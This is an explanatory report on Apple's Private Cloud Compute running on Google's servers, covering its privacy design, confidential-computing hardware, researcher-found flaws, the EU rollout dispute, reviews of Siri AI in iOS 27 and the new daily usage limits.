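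Stateless computation means a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. The software deletes the data when it finishes and regularly clears the memory it used. As a further safeguard, the server encrypts its storage with a random key that it loses at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

This requirement is a little harder to interpret for conversations. In July 2026 Apple added a chapter to its PCC security guide on a "Multi-Turn Agent", which uses a persistent connection with "bounded cross-request state", according to the contents list published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents. Apparently, a server can keep some data between requests in the same conversation, instead of erasing everything after each answer. This is compatible with Apple's promise if the server erases the data when the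 conversation ends.

Apple also requires enforceable guarantees, meaning that the technology must prevent a leak even if staff make a mistake. In an ordinary cloud service, the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, often decrypts them first. An engineer who turns on extra logging to find a fault could then accidentally record thousands of private requests. PCC's load balancers can't decrypt requests because they don't have the keys.

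Under the rule of no privileged runtime access, Apple's engineers can't log in to a running server, even during an outage. Apple left out the remote command line and the debugging tools. Only measurements and error reports that Apple has defined in advance can leave the server.

Non-targetability, the least familiar of the five, means that an attacker who takes over one server should not be able to direct a particular person's requests to it. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), called this a "really interesting design idea" that nobody had applied to machine learning before. Each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, which the load balancer picks without knowing who is asking. Apple hasn't published the real numbers, but if there were 1,000 servers and each request went to a random group of ten, one compromised server could decrypt at most 1% of requests.

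The remaining requirement, verifiable transparency, is that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it. Apple promised to publish every production version within 90 days after adding it to its public log. Devices can therefore trust new software for weeks before any outsider has inspected it.

None of the five requirements specifies a make of chip, so Apple can say that they remain "exactly the same" at Google. But in the 2024 document, Apple also called its own server hardware the root of trust for the whole system. gentic.news' *Apple Ditches Apple Silicon Pledge* therefore treats the move as a broken promise. Apple may have kept the requirements, but it changed an important part of the system it described in 2024.

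### What happens to a request

Suppose someone asks Siri to move a dentist appointment to a free afternoon, and the phone sends the request to Cloud Pro. Apple has to check that the request comes from a genuine Apple device without learning whose device it is. Dittmar and colleagues describe how Apple does this with two kinds of token. The phone identifies itself once to get a long-lived token, then uses that token to get a batch of one-time tokens, which it uses for requests.

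Apple signs these tokens without seeing them, using a method called a blind signature. In simplified form, the phone chooses a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple

b = m × r^e mod n

where n and e are public and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Apple raises b to a secret power d, chosen so that it reverses e:

b^d mod n = m^d × r mod n

The phone divides out r and is left with m^d mod n, which is Apple's signature on m.

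In a small example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the token is 5, and the random number is 2. The phone sends 7, Apple returns 28, and the phone halves that to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the phone later spends the token, Apple sees 5 and 14. It had seen only 7 and 28 before, and it can't link the two pairs without knowing the random number. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

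The phone sends its traffic through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The load balancer receives the one-time token and a few details, such as which model the request needs, and suggests a group of servers that are probably free.

Each of those servers has to supply an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The attestation contains hashes, which are short codes calculated from the software. Changing even one byte of the software would change its hash. The phone compares the hashes with Apple's public log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can decrypt it. One of those servers runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

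| Who | What they can see | What they shouldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| The relay company | The phone's internet address | The request |
| The load balancer | The one-time token and the model needed | The request, the address and the user's name |
| The software on the server | The request and any personal data in it | The address and the user's account |
| Google, as owner of the server | Probably encrypted traffic and how busy the machine is | The request |

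The last row is an inference from the design, since Apple hasn't listed what Google can observe. The table also shows that the anonymity is limited, because a request about a dentist appointment may include the patient's name. An attacker who managed to read such a request could often tell whose it was.

### What replaces Apple's chips at Google

On Apple's servers, most of the protection depends on Apple's own chips and operating system. In Google's data centres, Apple has to get similar protection from parts made by three other companies.

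| Job | In Apple's data centers | In Google's data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Apple's chips | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, with Intel processors |
| Check the software at startup | Secure Boot and the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips | Google's Titan chip, among others |
| Isolate data during processing | Apple's restricted operating system | Intel TDX and NVIDIA Confidential Computing |
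| Protect the decryption keys | The Secure Enclave | A separate, isolated virtual machine |
| Detect tampered hardware | Inspection, seals and a tamper switch | A permanent ledger of the hardware |
| Approve the software | Apple | Apple |

Cloud companies usually run customers' software in virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a physical one. The software that manages them, called the host, can normally read their memory. Intel's TDX prevents this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory with a key the host can't get. A Google administrator who copied the memory couldn't read it.

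But the model runs on the GPUs, so protecting the Intel processor's memory isn't enough. NVIDIA Confidential Computing isolates the work on the GPU and encrypts data traveling to and from it. NVIDIA says software can also verify that a chip is genuine before sending it sensitive data.

Titan protects the machine before any of this starts. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, the chip sits between the memory that stores the startup code and the rest of the machine, so it can detect altered code before the machine runs it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google worked together on open-source host software for these servers so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

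Apple also carried over some protections from its own servers. A separate process handles incoming network data first, which limits the damage a malicious request can do. The software that runs the model restarts often, so an attacker who got in wouldn't keep access for long.

### More companies to trust

An iPhone user whose request goes to Cloud Pro now depends on chips from Google, Intel and NVIDIA as well as on Apple. A serious mistake by any of these companies might expose data.

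For any component that an attacker could use to steal data, Apple bases the attestation on at least two "roots of trust" from independent companies. A root of trust is the part, usually a chip with a secret key, that is used to verify everything else. If someone stole one of Intel's keys and used it to make a fake server look genuine, the check based on the second company's chip should still fail.

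This protects users better against an outsider than against Google. Titan is Google's chip, so if it is one of the two roots for a component, a dishonest Google would only have to defeat the other one, though that would still be very difficult. Apple hasn't said which pairs of chips it uses, so it's hard to know how often Google supplies one of them.

Apple also keeps control of the software. Google can't install a version of its own that copies requests, because Apple's devices would refuse to send anything to it. MacRumors reports that Apple told journalists in June that outsiders could verify the NVIDIA servers as well. (The phrase "ambiguous confidential compute" in its account is apparently a mistranscription, perhaps of "NVIDIA confidential compute".)

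### Google has the machines

Because Google has physical possession of the servers, it has opportunities that software rules can't remove. Someone with access to a server could swap a part for a modified one, or attach equipment to try to read signals between the chips.

Apple responds by keeping an "append-only" ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC. People can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. If someone tried to add an unlisted machine to the system or replaced a listed part, the records wouldn't match. But the ledger seems less useful against someone who attaches a probe to a machine already listed.

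Apple described more checks for its own servers. It photographed the components at high resolution during manufacturing, sealed each machine and activated a tamper switch. It then inspected the servers again at the data center with an outside observer. Apple didn't mention equivalent steps at Google in its June statement.

The other defense is non-targetability. A Google employee who broke into one server would get a small, random share of requests and could not single out those of a politician or a former partner. Breaking into many servers would take more resources and be easier to notice. This defense is weaker against a deliberate effort by Google, which is better placed than one employee to break into many servers, though doing so would put its cloud business at risk.

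Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data in a case where Apple would have fought the order in court. If the system works as described, Google has nothing readable to hand over, because the servers delete requests and Google doesn't have the keys. A government could instead order a company to change the system. Apple would have to approve any new software that let the government read requests and list it in the public log, where researchers might eventually find it. An order to help with a secret physical attack would be harder to detect.

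### The weaknesses of confidential computing

NVIDIA says of its technology that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Products of this kind are designed to achieve that, but researchers keep finding flaws in them. Google Cloud's *Release notes* reported a vulnerability in the firmware of Intel TDX in February 2026, and Google Cloud reported another in August, during the Siri AI preview. In both notices, Google Cloud said that a fix was under way, but not whether the flaw affected the servers Apple uses.

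In a side-channel attack, someone works out secrets from indirect evidence, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. This can work even when the code has no mistakes, and memory encryption alone doesn't hide the evidence.

Apple largely agrees with this criticism. It said in June that it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop such attacks. An ordinary confidential virtual machine is designed to keep out a hostile host. Apple uses this protection too, but also requires the host to prove that it is running approved software, so an attacker who wanted to spy on the virtual machine from the host would first have to get past the host's own checks.

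Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, made the same argument at a conference in June. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that he divided cloud AI into four levels. At Level 0, users depend mainly on the company's policies. Level 1 adds sealed servers with verified startup software, and Level 2 adds public transparency, anonymous requests and non-targetability. Level 3 also defends against side-channel attacks and tampered hardware. The scale is useful for comparing services, but Apple designed it around its own system's features, so a high rating isn't independent evidence.

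### What outside researchers found

Apple has made PCC easier to study than most cloud services. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools for running a copy of the server software on a Mac, released part of the source code, and offered rewards of up to $1 million for reporting flaws. All the findings below concern PCC on Apple's own servers.

Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices follow the published protocol, but found that the servers checked tokens less strictly than the documentation described. The researchers could use a one-time token between two and five times. They could also combine tokens from two different Macs, although Apple said the servers checked that the tokens belonged together. The servers also accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had erased its signature.

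These faults mostly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service, and they don't let anyone read another person's request. One finding does affect privacy, because each one-time token comes with a number that can link it to the long-lived token, and so link a user's requests to each other. Only the server that processes a request should receive everything needed to make this link, so the risk is small unless someone compromises that server. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

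The study also found that the model's answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if the servers kept nothing. This is fairly weak evidence of deletion, because a server could save a request without using it in an answer. The software itself would provide stronger evidence, but Dittmar and colleagues complained that Apple publishes finished programs but only part of the source code, and that researchers can't rebuild the programs to check that the two match.

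The most serious known flaw was in the software that sets up a PCC server when it starts. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the security company Sentry describes how one of its researchers, working with Apple's tools, wrote files with full administrator rights and redirected the server's performance data to his own machine. Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) identifies him as Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj.

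Apple describes the problem in more restrained terms in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, saying that an attacker with a privileged position on the network "may be able to leak sensitive information" and that it has fixed the problem. Apple appears to have taken it seriously, since the $150,000 reward is the maximum it lists for reaching users' data from such a position. Selmanaj demonstrated the attack on a virtual copy of the server, which held no customers' requests.

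Attestation lets a phone confirm that a server started with the software Apple published, but not that the software is free of mistakes. Publishing the software helped in this case, because an outsider found the flaw and Apple corrected it.

### What had arrived by the release

Apple said in June that PCC at Google would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, so people who tried Siri AI that summer may have sent requests to servers that lacked some of them. Apple didn't say which were missing. It did say that its devices would only trust software it had approved, and it made no exception for the preview.

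The wording implies that the protections would be complete by the end of the summer. Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September, but it doesn't seem to have announced that the work was finished, so users can't tell from its public statements whether the protections are complete.

Apple also promised to publish all the software for the Google servers, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. Access to live servers is particularly important because a Mac can't easily imitate a machine with NVIDIA chips. There appears to be no public notice that any of this was available by the release. Apple had said only that details of the research program and an updated security guide would come "later this year", so it hadn't necessarily missed a deadline.

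ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Apple made a large update to the guide on 7 July and a small one on 14 August, and lists no later change as of 8 October. The July version added chapters on conversations, speech and image generation, but none of the chapter titles or summaries mentions Google, Intel or NVIDIA.

Ernst & Young's formal audit doesn't cover the new servers either. The firm examined Apple's controls over how it prepares PCC servers, but Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the expansion.

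In June a developer asked on Apple's forum, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, how users could verify where a request had been processed and whether the original guarantees held for every supplier's hardware. The published design gives a reasonable answer to the second question, but researchers would need the software that runs at Google to confirm it, because a hash in a public log is of little use without the program itself.

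## How well did the rebuilt Siri work once people had it?

Reviewers mostly liked Siri AI. In tests during the summer of 2026, it found information in people's messages and emails and could use what was on the screen, but it was less reliable at taking actions inside apps. The reviewers used unfinished versions of iOS 27, and none of them seems to have scored a fixed set of tasks or timed the answers. There appears to be no comparable test of the version Apple released in September.

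### What Apple released, and to whom

Apple still called Siri AI a beta when it released iOS 27 on 14 September. The release notes, reproduced in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, describe it as "rolling out to users", so some people may have had to wait for it after updating. At first it worked only in English. French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish were due in October, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026). MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple released iOS 27.2 on 26 October with new Siri AI languages. The 27.2 updates also added Siri AI tools, according to Washenko's *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* (2026).

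Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a later model, so the standard iPhone 15 from 2023 can't run it. It also runs on the Vision Pro headset and on every iPad and Mac with an M1 chip or newer. Apple supports recent watches too, but only with a compatible iPhone nearby.

The June announcement did not include Apple TV or the HomePod speaker, although Apple was promoting "One Siri" across its products. 9to5Mac's *tvOS 27 to add Siri AI for Apple TV 4K* later reported a leak pointing to a version of the rebuilt Siri for Apple TV. It is unclear whether Apple released that version in tvOS 27 or in the October updates.

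Apple said Siri AI would not be available in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements. In the European Union, Apple offered it on the Mac and Vision Pro but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch.

### The dispute with the European Union

Apple blames the delay of Siri AI in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says regulators would make the company give any competing assistant direct access to private data and control of other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

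Apple's security concern is reasonable because an attacker who hijacks an assistant with access to messages and payments could do serious damage. But under Apple's plan, competitors might have waited up to a year and a half for access that Siri had from the start, which is probably why regulators objected. A Commission spokesman publicly disputed Apple's explanation the next day, according to WOKV's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

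Apple and the EU kept talking, and Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* describes a call on the subject at about the end of June. They didn't reach an agreement in time for the release. Van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026) reports that in early October Gurman thought a further delay of about five months was the best case. That would mean March 2027 at the earliest. According to the same article, Gurman sees the delay as a way for Apple to pressure the Commission.

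### How reviewers tested it

Gizmodo published one of the longer tests, after a month with the beta. Joanna Stern, formerly of The Wall Street Journal, used the new Siri for a week, according to 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI*. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, a regular Gemini user, also tested it for a week. The reviewer in Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026) installed the developer beta in June and compared the two assistants over two days.

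Stern thought Siri was finally good. Android Authority's reviewer was impressed but called it a "solid start" rather than a finished product. The Tom's Guide reviewer said it was far from polished enough for most people.

Tests like these are a good way to find out whether an assistant is useful, because the reviewers have years of real messages and photos on their phones. They are a much worse way to measure how often it fails, because each reviewer asked different questions and nobody else can repeat a test that depends on one person's inbox. A better test would be to load the same invented messages, appointments and photos onto several phones, make each request ten times, and record the result and the time taken.

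### The three abilities Apple promised in 2024

MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* says Apple delivered the features it had promised two years earlier. The tests support this fairly well for personal data and screen awareness, but only partly for actions in apps. Buyers who waited may also get more from the settlement than the $7 per phone that an equal split would give them. MacRumors reported that lawyers expect to pay at least $61 per eligible iPhone, which implies claims for at most about 11% of the 36 million phones.

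Siri's use of personal data impressed reviewers most. In a June test republished on techyes.pages.dev, the reviewer asked when some rented camera gear was due back. Siri found the due date, Friday, in a calendar event and an email. The task resembles Apple's old example about Mom's flight but is easier, because Siri didn't have to look up live information.

Siri also made mistakes. In a test republished by askhoma.pages.dev as *I Let Siri AI Show Me Around San Francisco*, Reece Rogers asked for photos of eating hot pot with friends. Siri found the dinner but added pictures of the group in a hot tub. A search by meaning should be able to tell the two apart, so Siri may have matched the word "hot" or confused two scenes of friends around steaming water. The mistake was harmless because Rogers could see it, but it would have mattered more if Siri had then sent the photos to someone.

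Screen awareness came closest to being tested repeatedly. The techyes.pages.dev reviewer found that Siri consistently used what was on the screen when given requests such as "add these events to my calendar." The reviewer also admitted they had not really stress tested the assistant, so the result is encouraging but provides little evidence of how Siri handles crowded screens or badly designed apps.

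Actions in apps were the weakest of the three. Apple lists "rotate a photo left" among the things Siri can do, but when Gizmodo's reviewer asked for it, Siri opened the crop tool and said the user could rotate the photo there. Siri did better with a harder request, to find things Dad liked and draft an email to Mom suggesting one of them for Father's Day. It worked out from the phone's contents that the reviewer had considered AirPods 4 as a gift and wrote the email, but didn't address it to Mom.

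Siri failed at a single step in one of Apple's own apps but did most of a task with several steps, so the number of steps evidently isn't the only thing that makes a request hard. Language models are best at searching and writing, whereas rotating a photo depends on Siri choosing the right action and the app carrying it out. A better model would help only with choosing the action.

### Were February's faults still there?

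In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the new Siri was slow, misread some requests, cut off fast speakers, handed questions to ChatGPT unnecessarily and was unreliable inside apps. Gizmodo's test shows that Siri was still unreliable inside apps that summer. There is less evidence on whether the other problems persisted.

Speed seems to have improved. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* reports that answers to typed questions came "a few seconds later". That impression comes from a beta and doesn't cover the complex requests that Bloomberg said were slowest. Because the questions were typed, it also doesn't show whether Siri still interrupts people, which no reviewer seems to have checked systematically.

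Some requests still failed completely. In *Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user asked the beta "When is the next Friday the 13th?" and repeatedly got an error message. Another user had seen the same problem since the first beta, and an Apple employee asked whether it persisted in the fourth, which Apple released on 20 July. A phone could answer that question from its own calendar, but other simple factual questions failed too, so Siri may have been sending them all to a server or search service it couldn't reach, rather than misunderstanding them. Forum threads attract people with problems, so this one doesn't show how common the fault was.

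A Techlicious reviewer who tested Siri in July hadn't caught it inventing an answer, and said it admitted when it couldn't find something. Siri also responded well to a correction about a transaction. The reviewer didn't say how many answers the test covered. Even 50 answers with none invented would be compatible with a true rate of invented answers of nearly 6%, and a reviewer can overlook a plausible invention.

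Siri's reliance on ChatGPT was mostly no longer visible. At demonstrations in June, TechRadar saw Siri keep track of a conversation without asking whether to use ChatGPT. Apple chose those demonstrations, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test. A developer saw Siri hand a request to ChatGPT in the beta, according to the forum post *Siri shows contextual and “Siri AI” behaviour independently of Apple Intelligence activation*. But Apple Intelligence wasn't fully turned on for that developer, and the post doesn't establish that Siri could have answered by itself.

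### An assistant in a time of agents

Another criticism is that Apple caught up with the chatbots of 2024 just as its competitors moved on to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks mostly by themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, can write a program, run it, read the errors and fix them until the program works. In a July column, the writer at MacStories said that Siri AI still had many flaws, but admitted to being "too agent-pilled" to judge it easily. The writer had to relearn to think of Siri as a product that fits Apple's usual approach to design rather than one that takes over a day's work.

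That seems fair to both sides. Most iPhone owners don't need a phone to write software, and a person who wants to know when to return a rented camera gains nothing from an agent that can work all night. But Apple promised an assistant that acts across apps, and people also want help with tasks that take more than two or three steps. Someone planning a family holiday might want an assistant to compare flights, check everyone's calendar, book a hotel and deal with a cancellation a week later, which is far more than any of the reviewers' tasks required.

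IDC argues that Siri has an advantage because Apple has many years of personal context about its users, while OpenAI and Anthropic have only begun to collect it. TechRadar's reviewer thought Siri's main advantage over Gemini on Android was that Apple had built it into iOS, so users only had to swipe and ask a question.

The argument that Siri has an advantage in personal data is weaker against Google than against OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google also holds years of many people's email and calendars. Gemini can use Gmail and the user's calendar with the user's permission. Keeping Siri's index on the phone is better for privacy but doesn't necessarily lead to better answers.

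Siri's control of the device is harder for competitors to copy, at least on an iPhone, but EU regulators want Apple to share that advantage. If Apple has to give other assistants the same access, Siri will have to compete more on the quality of its answers.

### What the tests can't show about the models

TechRadar's reviewer liked not having to choose a model. Apple's software picks one without naming it, so the reviewer couldn't know whether an answer came from AFM 3 Core on the phone or AFM 3 Cloud Pro in a data center. The comparisons with Gemini therefore compare the two products rather than the models alone. If Siri gives a worse answer, the cause may be a small model, a poor search, or the software that chose the small model for a hard question.

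Reviewers also disagreed about the role of Google's Gemini. Techlicious wrote that Siri could pass the hardest questions to Gemini, while Engadget wrote that Apple had used Gemini to train Siri's models. Neither could have learned this by using Siri, because a good answer would look the same in both cases.

It was hard to tell the old Siri from the new one in the beta. The developer who reported the ChatGPT handover also saw Siri remember the subject of earlier questions while Apple Intelligence was only partly active. A reviewer therefore can't safely assume that a natural conversation means the new models are running.

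Testers could learn more by using the iPhone's exportable privacy report to separate answers that used a server from those that didn't. Repeating the requests offline would show what the phone can do by itself. Neither method would necessarily distinguish AFM 3 Cloud from Cloud Pro.

### The daily limits

Apple's support page on Apple Intelligence limits says that features using the server models will have usage limits "to ensure a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone", and that more access will be available for a fee. On 16 November Apple released the second test version of iOS 27.3, which gives each device a free daily allowance. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) notes that Apple hasn't said how large the allowance is.

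*苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of MacRumors' reporting, gives the most detailed description of the daily usage limits. Setting a timer or sending a text remains unlimited. The limits apply to complex Siri requests that need a server, such as working out when to leave for an appointment, and to image generation, some photo edits, automated shortcuts that use the server models, and other companies' apps that run on Private Cloud Compute. Unused allowance doesn't carry over to the next day.

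People can raise the limit with iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service. *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) reports that an anonymous tester known as Pdfu found a free allowance of 20 "tokens" per device in the test version. These tokens are units of usage, not the pieces of words that a language model processes. The last column shows what each plan would provide on one device if the figure of 20 is right.

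| iCloud+ plan | Monthly price | Limit compared with the free one | Tokens per day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times | 40 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | 100 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | 200 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | 400 |

Members of a family plan share the extra allowance, first come, first served.

Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*, reported on 2 December that the free limit would fall from 320 requests to 20. If so, only the $59.99 plan would restore the limit people had been getting free. But the comparison counts each token as one request, and Apple says limits may depend on a request's complexity. If a complex request uses several tokens, 20 tokens might cover only a few questions like the one about Dad's gift.

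Apple could still change the limits before it releases iOS 27.3, and its Apple Intelligence terms let it change them at any time afterwards. Cost is probably one reason for the limits, since Apple pays for the computing used by every request that reaches a server. The limits also make Siri a poor basis for an agent, which might call a server model dozens of times during one task.

The same update gives people more reasons to use Siri. The first test version lets Siri control more across apps (Pandey, 2026, *iOS 27.3 beta 1*), and the second lets it use health data and whole web pages (Levytam, 2026, *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2*). A question about a long web page is probably too much for the smaller on-device model, so these additions could use up the free allowance faster.
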